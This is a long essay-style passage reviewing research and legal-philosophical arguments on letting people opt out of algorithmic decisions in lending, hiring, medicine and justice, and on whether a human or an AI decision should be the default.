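Some researchers have tried to design a choice that can't leave any group worse off. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied medical models that use personal facts such as age, sex or HIV status. Patients usually can't refuse to provide these facts or find out whether providing them helps. Joren and colleagues built "participatory" classifiers, which let each person decide whether to report such a fact and show how much reporting it should improve the prediction's accuracy.

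A small invented example in the paper shows why this can help. A generic model that ignores age and sex makes 50 errors on 101 patients. A personalised model makes only 24, but all of them are about older women, for whom the generic model makes none. If older women can stay with the generic model while the groups that benefit use the personalised one, the errors disappear.

The design requires that people who report a fact get more accurate predictions, on average, than if they had withheld it, and that people who report nothing do at least as well as under the best generic model. The software tests each possible question on past data and drops those that don't help. In one system for predicting deaths in intensive care, also giving their age would reduce error by an estimated 21.5% for HIV-positive patients aged 30 or over. Younger HIV-positive patients would gain nothing, so the system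 doesn't use their age.

Joren and colleagues tested the approach on six clinical prediction tasks. In five of them, a standard personalised model was significantly less accurate for at least one group than a generic model. Letting people choose between those two models removed this harm in all five tasks, but changed the overall error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy improved more when systems could also draw on further models, including ones trained for particular groups, which cut the error rate by about 1 to 11 percentage points.

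No patients took part. The researchers assumed that people would report a fact whenever the displayed gain was positive, and they did not offer a human alternative. They also assumed that people want accurate predictions. This second assumption is reasonable for someone who wants to know if she has sleep apnoea, but not for a borrower who expects to default. The researchers accept that it also fails in some medical settings, such as when a prediction of organ failure affects who gets a transplant.

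A bank could still borrow the idea by telling applicants how often the model and the officers had been wrong about people with similar files. A recent immigrant might learn that officers make fewer mistakes about people without a credit history, while a self-employed builder who distrusts the model might learn that it is more accurate for applicants like him. The bank would need outcomes from both tracks for each kind of applicant, and these are rarely available for small groups.

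The bank would also have to be careful about retraining its model. Joren and colleagues warn that data collected after people start opting out no longer represent everyone. If most immigrants opt out and the bank retrains the model only on people who didn't, it may become worse for the immigrants who still use it.

### When an opt-out makes outcomes fairer

An opt-out changes a group's approval rate by the share of its members who use it, multiplied by the difference between the officers' and the model's approval rates for those people. The table applies this to two equally qualified groups, A and B, when the model is biased against A.

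| Who opts out | Officers approve | Bank approves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 55% of A, 60% of B | 5 points |
| 20% of A, 5% of B | 75% of both | 59% of A, 60.75% of B | 1.75 points |
| 20% of both | 75% of both | 59% of A, 63% of B | 4 points |
| 5% of A, 20% of B | 75% of both | 56% of A, 63% of B | 7 points |
| 20% of both | 65% of A, 75% of B | 57% of A, 63% of B | 6 points |

The opt-out narrows the gap between groups most when the people the model misjudges are the ones who choose human review. It widens the gap when the better-treated group uses it more, or when the officers are more biased than the model. Equal uptake therefore doesn't guarantee a narrower gap. In early results from Indianapolis, help with tax appeals led to more tax cuts only for owners who weren't Black or Hispanic, which suggests that this is a problem in practice.

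Unequal use of the opt-out does more harm when places are limited. A bank can lend to more people in group B without refusing anyone in group A, but an employer with ten vacancies can't hire more people from one group without hiring fewer from the other. If human reviewers are more lenient, each extra job offer that group B gains by opting out is one that someone else loses, often a person who did not know they could opt out.

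An organisation can tell which row it is in only if it records uptake and results by group. That is often difficult, since about 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no race on record. If it has the data and finds that its model underrates group A, it can correct the model and close the five-point gap without anyone opting out. An opt-out is more useful against errors that nobody has found yet, or that affect too few people to appear in the statistics. To catch these, the bank has to rely on applicants who suspect that something is wrong and on officers who can check.

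## Do opt-outs raise trust and the sense of fair treatment?

An opt-out box might change how loan applicants feel about a bank even if they leave it blank. Many would do so, and the bank's model would then decide their applications as it would have without the box. Feeling fairly treated is different from having good reason to trust a decision. An applicant can be reassured by a loan officer who merely copies the model's score, or resent a correct decision by the model. Her feelings don't determine what she will do, since people who need a loan or a job often put up with a process they dislike.

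### What job seekers say they prefer

The most direct evidence comes from *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by.

This is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe each option by several randomly set features and work out from thousands of choices how much each feature matters. Because the features were set at random, systems with an opt-out were, on average, no more accurate than systems without one and no more likely to offer an appeal, so if people chose them more often, the opt-out must be the reason.

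The descriptions stated what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%) and whether the decisions were made by AI alone, by a human who reviewed every applicant with suggestions from AI, or by a human who reviewed only those who had passed an AI screen. A system could also offer an explanation, a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out), human re-review after a rejection (the appeal) and an independent audit for bias.

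| Change to a hiring system | Rise in probability of being chosen | Share who would choose it over an otherwise identical system |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 0.287 | 79% |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 | 79% |
| Human decides after an AI screen, instead of AI alone | 0.257 | 76% |
| Appeal | 0.156 | 66% |
| Opt-out | 0.129 | 63% |
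| Explanation | 0.128 | 63% |
| Bias audit | 0.068 | 57% |

The last column uses the researchers' linear model to estimate how often people would choose one system over another that differs in a single feature. Two identical systems would each get half the choices, so the feature's effect is added to 50%. Taking both kinds of human decision together, having a human decide raised the probability that a system was chosen by 27.2 percentage points, about as much as cutting the rate of wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points.

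The opt-out mattered almost twice as much to these job seekers as the bias audit, which mattered least. New York City's Local Law 144 requires the audit but doesn't guarantee an opt-out.

### Correcting mistakes or showing respect

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people care about how a decision is made as well as the outcome. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people want control over the result. On this view, a job applicant values an opt-out because a human might avoid a mistake that the AI would make. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also read a procedure as a sign of whether those in charge respect them. If so, an applicant could value the opt-out even when a human would reach the same result.

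In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley let some people give their views only after it was too late to change the decision. Those people still judged the process fairer than people with no say did, though less fair than people who could speak beforehand did. The desire for control can explain the benefit of speaking beforehand, but not why speaking too late was better than having no say. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001), reviewing research on fairness at work, add that people also care about fair treatment because they think it is morally right.

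Wang and colleagues used the error rate to test the first explanation. If job seekers want an opt-out only to escape wrongful rejection, they should want it more from a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than from one that rejects 10%. At the 10% rate, the opt-out raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.122. At 30%, this effect changed by only 0.005, whereas it would have been about 0.37 if the opt-out's value had grown in proportion to the mistakes.

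An ordinary significance test can't establish that a change is negligible, because a study that is too small can miss a real change. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test. They decided in advance that changes smaller than 0.05 in either direction would not matter, then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval, the range of plausible values, fell within that limit. For the opt-out, the interval ran from −0.016 to 0.026, which would fall within even a limit of 0.03. The appeal and the bias audit also passed the test.

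The effect of human involvement changed with the error rate, but not in the way the error-correction theory predicts. It was smaller at the 30% error rate (0.239) than at 10% (0.285). That fall was not significant under an alternative statistical model, so it may not be real.

These results are evidence against the idea that job seekers value an opt-out according to how many mistakes it could fix. They are much weaker evidence that job seekers value it as a sign of respect. The survey didn't state how accurate the human alternative was, and applicants might expect an employer with a bad AI system to have careless recruiters too. Every AI system in the experiment made errors, so the researchers couldn't observe what an opt-out is worth when there is nothing to correct. They also note that people may lose faith in appeals as errors increase, which would cancel out the greater need for appeals.

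Self-interest can also lead people to prefer human review for reasons that have little to do with mistakes. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) argue that people want control to improve their chances of a favourable result, and that they see human reviewers as easier to influence than algorithms. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. An applicant who doubts her qualifications could want a sympathetic recruiter even if the AI rarely rejects good candidates.

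Participants may also have just counted the attractive features in each description. They noticed the error rate, choosing systems with 10% errors 64% of the time, those with 20% errors 50% of the time and those with 30% errors 36% of the time. But someone who adds a point for accuracy and a point for an opt-out, without asking how the two interact, would produce the pattern that the researchers found. Two other results fit this explanation. Participants valued the opt-out as much when a human already made the decision as when AI decided alone, although it offers less in the first case. Their preference for AI suggestions over an AI screen also stayed the same as errors rose, even though suggestions let a human see the applicants whom the AI would reject and a screen does not.

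The choices were hypothetical, and the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, so they don't represent all American job seekers. They had to pick one of the two systems. The features also came with no drawbacks. An opt-out that delayed the interview by a week would probably have attracted fewer people, as the popularity of the faster AI interviewer in the Philippines suggests.

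### Why other studies give different answers

Human involvement mattered most to the American job seekers, but it made no detectable difference in an earlier experiment on loans. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a story in which a bank refuses someone's online loan application. Versions of the story differed in whether the bank explained its decision, whether the applicant could appeal, and whether a bank employee checked cases where the algorithm had low confidence.

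The right to appeal made the process seem considerably fairer, but oversight by an employee did not. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had some effect. In exploratory results, oversight slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was. Yet in written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some who had read that an employee already oversaw the algorithm.

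The experiments probably gave different results because the human played a different role in each. An employee who checks only doubtful cases may never have looked at Kim's application, whereas the human in the hiring experiment made the final decision. The hiring experiment also showed participants several systems side by side, which draws attention to any difference, while each participant in the loan experiment read only one story. Earlier research on combining humans and algorithms is also mixed. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Nagtegaal found that the combination can make managers' decisions seem fairer to public employees, but another team found no evidence that people consider it fairer than full automation. If the human's role explains the difference, an opt-out to a loan officer who decides the case should reassure people more than a promise that staff supervise the model.

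*What's the Appeal?*, a 2022 study by Lyons and others that Wang and colleagues also cite, found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Yurrita and colleagues found something similar when they compared two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and send new information to the same system. In the other, a different human would make a new decision using the original information. Participants rated the two about equally for procedural fairness, although an exploratory comparison suggested that they considered human review more ethical.

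Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, found a much weaker preference for humans than the hiring experiment did. They had about 9,000 Americans choose between decision-makers who granted bail or approved loans. Each description gave the rate of crime or loan default resulting from the decision-maker's choices, and how often the decision-maker wrongly jailed or refused white people and people from minorities. When the choice was between a human and an algorithm whose figures came from the same range, people chose the human about 54% of the time for bail and 52% for loans, compared with 77% for hiring.

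People may care more about having a human decide when they imagine themselves as the person judged, as the job seekers did, than when they evaluate decisions about others. But the human in the hiring experiment had help from AI, which participants may have seen as combining the strengths of both, while the human judge or bank manager worked alone. The bail and loan descriptions also gave more detail about performance, so participants had less reason to guess which decision-maker was better.

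Beliefs about accuracy still influenced their choices. Participants who thought humans were both fairer and more effective in the real world chose the human 63% of the time for bail and 59% for loans. Those who thought the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time for bail and 54% for loans. Some of the job seekers' preference for a human may likewise reflect a belief that humans make better decisions, regardless of the error rate in the description.

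Better performance could outweigh the preference for humans. A majority would have preferred an algorithm to an otherwise identical judge if the algorithm produced a crime rate 8 percentage points lower. For loans, the researchers' estimates imply that a default rate about one point lower would be enough. The hiring experiment suggests that an employer would have to cut wrongful rejections by about 20 points to make up for removing the human, which is impossible if its system wrongly rejects only 10% of qualified applicants.

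People also gave less weight to group fairness in their choices than in their stated principles. About a quarter of Bansak and Paulson's participants named it as their top priority. But in the bail scenario, they valued removing a 20-point gap between the error rates for white and minority defendants only as much as lowering both rates by 3 points. This may help explain why job seekers cared so little about a bias audit, which doesn't give individuals a way to challenge a rejection.

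A small amount of control can make people more willing to accept an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Many more chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. The researchers concluded that people want some control rather than as much as possible.

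In the earlier studies, participants who could adjust the algorithm also made better forecasts, unlike those in Sele and Chugunova's experiment. This is probably because being able to adjust it led them to give up their own, less accurate forecasts, whereas Sele and Chugunova's participants had equally good estimates whichever option they chose.

Both experiments gave control to people using an algorithm, not to the people it assessed. For a loan applicant, the closest equivalent, which neither experiment tested, would be a chance to correct the data or add a comment before the model decides. If that satisfied most people's wish for control, a bank could reassure them without moving their applications to a less accurate human.

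### Reassurance from an opt-out that nobody uses

An opt-out can reassure people who never use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair the students thought a process was, but actually speaking did not. Most evidence on opt-outs and appeals also concerns the effect of offering them. The job seekers saw only the word "Available", and the people who read about Kim never learned what an appeal would have achieved.

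People can reasonably feel reassured by an opt-out they never use, just as they can by a working fire exit. A loan applicant who doesn't opt out of the model's decision still benefits in this way if a loan officer would have judged her case independently. If the officer would have copied the model's score, the bank is misleading her. The practical test is whether she would still feel reassured after learning what happens to people who opt out.

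The people in the 1990 experiment passed a version of this test, because they valued giving their views even though they knew the decision would not change. A bank could honestly offer something similar if it invited rejected applicants to explain their circumstances, told them that the refusal was final, and did not call the process a human review.

Organisations have an incentive to offer the cheapest version of an opt-out that people will accept. If applicants rate a bank as highly for running a complaint through the same software as for having a new person decide, the bank gains little by paying for the person. Published error rates for the model and the officers would give applicants better grounds for trust than a feeling of fairness, which good and bad banks can both produce.

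Even with an appeal, though, participants in the loan experiment on average disagreed that Kim had a voice in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express a view at −1.84 on average when no appeal was available, and at −0.81 and −0.65 with the two kinds of appeal. With an appeal, they rated Kim's influence over the outcome even lower than Kim's ability to express a view.

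Behaviour is a poor guide to these feelings. On a five-point scale, the American job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24, but rated employers' right to use AI to decide at only 2.85. About 8% doubted that right and still intended to apply. So an employer that introduces AI and sees no fall in applications can't conclude that applicants accept it. Chugunova and Luhan's students mostly chose the algorithm but rated decisions by humans as slightly fairer.

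### Trust after a human says no

An opt-out is least likely to raise trust when the human also refuses the applicant. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result is fair, while their opinion of the institution responsible depends more on whether the procedure is fair. A borrower refused by a loan officer may therefore be just as unhappy about the loan but think better of the bank for hearing her. Research also suggests that a fair procedure matters most to people who receive bad news. They have the most reason to notice whether the officer really considered their case.

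Experiments in which people contest decisions themselves are less encouraging than the story about Kim. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios describe a large online experiment on how users experience contesting a social media platform's decision against them. According to Yurrita and colleagues, none of the appeal designs made the decisions seem fairer. An appeal may look better to someone reading about it than to someone who has to use it, but the two experiments covered very different decisions, so comparing them can't settle this.

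A defective appeal process can itself become a grievance. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) examined the barriers that users, including activists and sex educators, met when they tried to recover lost posts or accounts through the platforms' automated appeals. It found loopholes that leave room for discrimination. Because the study focused on people who had run into trouble, and the appeals were automated, it can't show how often people keep their trust after a human rejects their appeal.

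To measure how an opt-out affects trust and the sense of fair treatment, a bank could offer it to a random half of its applicants and survey everyone after the decisions. It would need to compare all the applicants who were offered the opt-out with all those who weren't, because people who opt out may have trusted the bank less from the start. Some months later, the bank could survey the applicants whom an officer had refused and given reasons, to learn whether being heard still mattered to them despite the refusal.

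## Is there a right to a human decision even when it is less accurate?

If a bank's published error rates showed that its loan officers made more mistakes than its model, even about the applicants who ask for an officer, accuracy could not justify a right to an officer. Statistical judgment is usually at least as accurate as human judgment, so a general right to a human decision needs some other justification.

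Philosophers' and lawyers' justifications for a right to a human decision support different rules. Some support an opt-out, some an appeal, and others a ban on machine decisions, under which a human must decide even if the person affected doesn't want that. Some support only a better machine, which the legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks is usually the answer. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he rejects every general argument for the right and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He considers only decisions by public bodies, such as those on bail and welfare, so his conclusions may not apply to a bank.

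### Dignity and being reduced to data

Many defenders of the right start from dignity. Tamez and Symons write in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* that modern debates tend to connect dignity with the intrinsic value of each person. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues on this basis that society should not leave credit, health care, employment or criminal justice entirely to automated systems, and that humans should keep the final say or a power of review.

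The argument from dignity draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on dignity in 2006 when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances, reasoning that the law treated people as objects. Critics of AI decisions fear similar but much milder treatment when a model reduces an applicant to a row of data and assesses her by how other people behaved.

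Huq replies that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything until someone defines it. He cites a survey that found five uses of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. He also doubts that people always treat each other with more dignity than machines do. A welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a stranger who ranks her within minutes and may dislike her. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, find it easier to talk to than a person because they don't feel judged.

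These examples count against a ban on automated decisions, which would force the claimant to face an official even if she would rather deal with software, but not against an opt-out. If the same procedure humiliates one person and comforts another, and only they know which, letting each choose respects dignity better than using software for everyone. Huq suspects that the wish for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which today's children may not share. That may be true, but institutions accommodate many preferences when they can do so easily. How far they should accommodate this one depends on how many mistakes it causes and who suffers from them.

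A more precise complaint is that decisions about a person should rest on evidence about that person. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. The owner is probably right, but only the friend's belief would change if the screen changed colour.

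The difference between evidence about a person and statistics about similar people matters when an organisation accuses someone of having done something. If software suspends a driver for suspected fraud, and its only evidence is that drivers with similar records often cheat, he can fairly object that it would have suspended him whether or not he cheated. Such a rule also gives him no reason to be honest. Predictions are different, because nobody can observe today whether a borrower will repay next year, and a loan officer has to generalise from past borrowers too. The driver's objection therefore supports a ban on punishing people on statistics alone, whether a person or software decides, but it doesn't give a loan applicant a right to have a human decide.

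### Being judged by someone who could stand in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment without assuming that machines make mistakes, because they expect any argument from human accuracy to weaken as technology improves. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be exposed to the effects of such decisions, so that judge and judged could always change places, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant, whereas software never could be. They would accept machine jurors and judges if the legal system also had machine defendants.

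In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that the possibility of changing places makes people merciful, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. Huq had already rejected mercy as a basis for the right to a human decision, arguing that nobody is entitled to mercy. But a prisoner who has no right to a pardon can still have a right to ask someone who can grant one.

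Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a harder objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility serves other ends, and that a society with AI judges might achieve them in other ways. For example, if the aim is to stop people from imposing harsh treatment they will never face, it might be enough for citizens who could end up in court to approve the AI judge's rules. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez deny that role-reversibility is only a means to other ends. They call it a "deontic" reason, one that holds whatever the results, even if machines outperform people in every measurable way. Readers who value being judged by an equal only for its effects will side with Ebrahimi Afrouzi.

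The argument fits the criminal jury, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, much better than it fits lending. Jurors are ordinary citizens exercising public power, so their verdicts can be seen as a form of self-government, while a loan officer makes decisions for a business. Even in criminal trials, the argument supports banning AI verdicts more than it supports letting defendants opt out of them. If human judgment is part of how a democracy governs itself, the defendant isn't the only person with a stake in it. American federal courts already treat the jury partly in this way, since a defendant can waive it only if the prosecutor and the judge agree.

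*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) also leads towards a ban, but for a different reason. It opposes contracts that draw people into automated adjudication, and argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if the deal would leave them better off. Suppose a bank took half a percentage point off the interest rate for anyone who waived human review. Many of those who accepted would badly need the money. Forbidding the discount would protect their right to human review but make their loans more expensive, and many of them would rather have the discount. The case for forbidding it is stronger if waivers harm other people, for instance because the bank stops offering human review once too few borrowers have kept their right to it.

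### Contesting a decision

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for AI systems as a whole. They model it on due process, the legal principle that the state owes people notice and some kind of hearing before it acts against them. Their argument supports a right to appeal an AI decision, but it gives no reason to have a human decide from the start, when there is nothing yet to contest.

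A case described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil shows why such a right is attractive. A federal housing programme refused to help Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person took the trouble to check the result.

Huq offers several reasons not to build a right on cases like Catherine Taylor's. For every Catherine there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor", his name for someone whom the machine correctly refused and who appeals anyway. A reviewer can't reliably tell them apart, and when an Elizabeth wins, a needier family may go without help. The law also often fixes in advance which facts count, as a speed limit does, so a person's other reasons can't change the result. If a model leaves out something relevant, the agency should correct the model for everybody, and Huq fears that fixing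 one case at a time would delay this.

These objections are stronger against appeals that raise new considerations than against appeals like Taylor's. The record in her case was wrong under the existing rules, and a second person could check it without weighing any fact that the rules ignored. An agency could limit appeals to errors of this kind, which someone like Elizabeth would find hard to fake. It could also use each successful appeal to look for other people with the same fault in their records. Huq accepts that individual review might help to diagnose problems in the system.

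His most striking evidence against human discretion comes from sentencing. US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, a simple formula, until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Sentences for similar crimes then varied much more from judge to judge, and in some places the variation almost doubled. One study found that a defendant could get an extra six months by being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. This is good evidence that discretion reduced consistency, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because no later event can prove a sentence right. The change also gave judges more freedom in every case, whereas an appeal would affect only the people who asked for one.

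A right to contest doesn't always require a human reviewer. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the usual reason for wanting one, that people can take in new arguments and change their minds in ways a mechanical process can't. The essay adds that attaching human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The difference between people and machines has also narrowed, since a language model can now read an applicant's letter and produce a new answer that takes it into account. If a second, independent AI system did this more accurately than a person, someone who cares only about having her arguments considered should prefer that system. The organisation would still need people responsible for correcting the system's mistakes, but they wouldn't have to decide each case.

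### Being an exception to the rule

In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2023), the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan point out that a rule can be highly accurate overall and still be wrong for a particular person. They argue that a decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits everyone, and should apply it to someone only after taking care to exclude the possibility that she is an exception. This involves asking how well the rule reflects her individual circumstances, how uncertain its prediction is, and how serious the harm from a mistake would be. The decision-maker owes more care when the potential harm is greater, so a prison sentence needs far more checking than a film recommendation.

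A model's prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. Suppose a bank's model gives two loan applicants the same 70% chance of repaying. The bank has lent to thousands of people like the first, and 70% of them repaid. It has lent to only three people like the second, so her figure is little more than a guess. An officer who reconsiders the first application will probably only add noise, because the remaining uncertainty is about the future. The officer has a better chance of helping the second applicant by finding missing facts, such as a credit record from abroad.

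Under Cen and Raghavan's argument, the bank has a duty of care even if an applicant asks for nothing. This is an advantage over an opt-out, because people with unusual files often don't know that the model handles them badly. But the duty doesn't always require a human decision. If officers are even less accurate than the model about the second applicant, sending her file to one of them doesn't meet it. The argument mainly supports a better automated system, one that measures how uncertain each prediction is and refers doubtful, high-stakes cases to whoever can find out more.

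Huq also thinks that machines are unsuited to decisions with too little historical data, decisions where no measurable outcome captures what matters, and decisions that involve moral judgment. Critics of software that rates teachers, for example, say that it can't measure what matters in teaching. Huq wrote before language models could produce reasoned rulings, but people still can't test such rulings for accuracy unless they agree on the values involved.

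Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated decision does little for people who are exceptions. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards, though he leaves most of the detail to later work. A system could meet those requirements and still misjudge the second applicant, who would then have no grounds for complaint. Huq accepts that this will happen to some people, and compares it with criminal trials, where proof beyond reasonable doubt still allows some wrongful convictions. But people who are wrongly convicted can appeal.

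### Who pays for the mistakes?

When Huq warns that undeserving people will win appeals, he assumes that other people will bear the consequences. They usually do in bail and welfare cases, but a patient who wants a doctor rather than an AI system to diagnose her takes most of the risk herself.

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a patient's right to opt out of AI in *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that doctors help patients form preferences and values and act on them, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that patients may have rational concerns about how AI will affect society once health care depends on it.

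Doctors help patients work out what they want, which is a good reason to discuss treatment with a doctor, but that doctor could still use an AI diagnosis. Bias and opacity are partly reasons to build a better system. But a more accurate system wouldn't satisfy a patient who worries about how AI will change health care, and it might worry her more. Her refusal resembles a conscientious objection, and an opt-out is the natural way to respect it.

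Respect for autonomy strengthens the case for a right to a human decision. Doctors must already accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment, even when they think it foolish. If a patient may refuse an operation, she should arguably also be able to refuse the software that recommends it. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) cites experiments in which patients would give up better care to have a human decide, and she considers this irrational. She may be right about patients who don't know how much accuracy they are giving up, but autonomy protects the choice of those who know and still prefer the doctor.

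Other decisions spread the cost of mistakes differently, as the table shows.

| Decision | If the human sees a problem that isn't there | If the human misses a real problem |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's own treatment | She has treatment she doesn't need | Her illness goes untreated |
| A loan | She goes without a loan she would have repaid | The bank loses money and may charge other borrowers more |
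| A scarce job | She loses the job | A better candidate loses the job |
| Bail | The defendant waits in jail needlessly | Someone else may become the victim of a crime |

A patient is harmed whether the mistake is too much treatment or too little. A loan applicant, job applicant or defendant is harmed mainly by decisions that are too harsh, and other people bear the harm when a decision is too lenient. Many people also choose a human because they hope for leniency, which makes lenient mistakes more likely. Autonomy gives people a right to take risks with their own lives, but not to pick a more lenient judge when others bear the risk, so it supports an opt-out much more strongly for the patient than for the others.

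A bank can sometimes charge the cost of human decisions to the people who choose them. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 borrowers got their loans through an officer, and 6% of them default, compared with 4% if the model had decided. If each default costs $5,000, the 20 extra defaults cost the bank $100,000, which is $10 per borrower if everyone shares it or $100 per person who opted out. A $100 fee would spare the other borrowers that cost, but some applicants couldn't afford to opt out. Spreading the cost may be fairer if most borrowers value having the choice. Neither method helps the candidate who lost a job or the victim of a crime.

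Patients' choices can burden other people too. Refusing an operation frees a surgeon's time, but refusing an AI diagnosis takes up more of a doctor's time, which other patients may need. If the doctor then misses an infection, it can spread to others. Autonomy therefore gives a patient a strong claim to refuse the AI, but a weaker claim to have a doctor replace it straight away.

A preference for human judgment can also harm people who never expressed it. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using software that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. The people who took over had a far lower success rate, so residents waited longer for bad pipes to be removed. Shany, in a white paper on AI and human rights, suggests that more accurate AI systems could better protect rights in areas such as health, even as profiling and opacity threaten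 other rights. One person's right to a human decision may therefore conflict with another's right to safety or care.

### When a human and a machine both contribute

A right to a human decision also requires a definition of what counts as a human decision. *The right to human decision* argues that governments must deal with the blurred line between human and AI decisions before they introduce the right.

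Huq shows that people shape even systems that seem fully automatic. They choose a model's design, select and label its training data, adjust it and maintain it. If any human contribution were enough, every automated decision would count as human. He concludes that a right to a human decision makes sense only as a rule about timing, under which a person must either exercise judgment after the software has assessed the particular case or decide the case without the software.

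Human decisions also depend on machines. A loan officer may read a credit bureau's score, a recommendation from the bank's own model, or a language model's summary of a long file. Hiding the recommendation from her achieves little if she follows the bureau's score instead. A summary can influence her just as much, because she can't consider a fact that it leaves out.

A right to a human decision can be meaningful, but the law or bank that offers it has to say what the human will do and which software she will use. The answer depends on why people want a human. Someone who wants an equal to judge her needs a person who takes responsibility for the judgment, and that person can use software much as a judge uses a legal database. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs a reviewer with the power to change it. A patient who objects to AI in medicine on principle will want a doctor who hasn't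 read the software's analysis. A form that offers just "a human decision" could disappoint any of them. A bank could avoid this by stating, for example, that the officer will see the applicant's credit score but not the result from the bank's own model.

### Is there a right to refuse a human?

Lobel argues for "automation rights", meaning a right to demand AI and a duty to use it where it outperforms people. She observes that lawmakers have produced hundreds of proposals to restrict AI and virtually none to require it, even where automation is safest. She wants lawmakers to compare humans and machines on the same criteria, including accuracy, access, explainability, how easily people can trace failures, and how well each can improve. This is fair, because many critics judge AI by its failures without asking how often people fail at the same task.

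In some circumstances Lobel would go further and prohibit human intervention. Her best examples are tasks with an agreed goal. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they use autopilot and accurate instruments. Governments could also clear criminal records automatically once people become eligible, so that they don't have to apply. Judging people is harder. Lobel says that tools such as COMPAS reduce racial bias overall, but the evidence on algorithms and racial gaps is much more mixed. Prohibiting intervention is also dangerous when software develops a fault. In Allegheny County, child-welfare workers compensated for many scores that were wrongly low, which they could do only because the county let them override the tool.

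Most of the arguments for refusing a machine work just as well for refusing a human. A borrower who expects a loan officer to be prejudiced has as good a claim based on dignity as one who hates being reduced to data. Huq suggests that dealing with software might spare welfare recipients some stigma. A patient can also appeal to autonomy if she prefers an AI diagnosis to her doctor's, and if the AI is more accurate, her choice is less likely to harm anyone else. An applicant refused by a loan officer could request that a model check the decision, just as others request that an officer check a model's. The argument from role-reversibility is the exception, because a defendant who asks for a machine judge still gives up judgment by an equal.

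The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public's preference for human decisions by government may eventually give way to demands for AI ones. A general right to demand an AI decision would be impractical, though, because a landlord with two flats can't be expected to build a model. Where an organisation offers both human and AI decisions, a right to refuse either one lets people choose whichever is more lenient, so the objection about harm to others applies again.

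Lobel's proposals also conflict on one point. She supports a right to demand AI but opposes a general right to know that AI made a decision, because she thinks disclosure can increase irrational distrust. A person can't use the right to demand AI without knowing whether a human or a machine would otherwise decide her case.

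## Should the human or the AI be the default?

When people can choose between a human decision and an AI one, the organisation still has to decide which of the two applies to those who don't choose, who are usually the majority. Many people do nothing even after they receive a decision. For example, most denials by private Medicare insurers and most home valuations in Cook County went unappealed.

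When few people opt out, the choice of default can affect total error much more than the opt-out does. Suppose a bank's model errs on 10% of applications and its loan officers err on 20%. If the model is the default and a random 5% of applicants switch to an officer, the total error rate rises from 10% to 10.5%. If an officer is the default and a random 5% switch to the model, the rate is 19.5%. A bank that knows both error rates should normally choose the default that makes fewer harmful mistakes about the people who won't switch.

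### How strongly defaults influence choices

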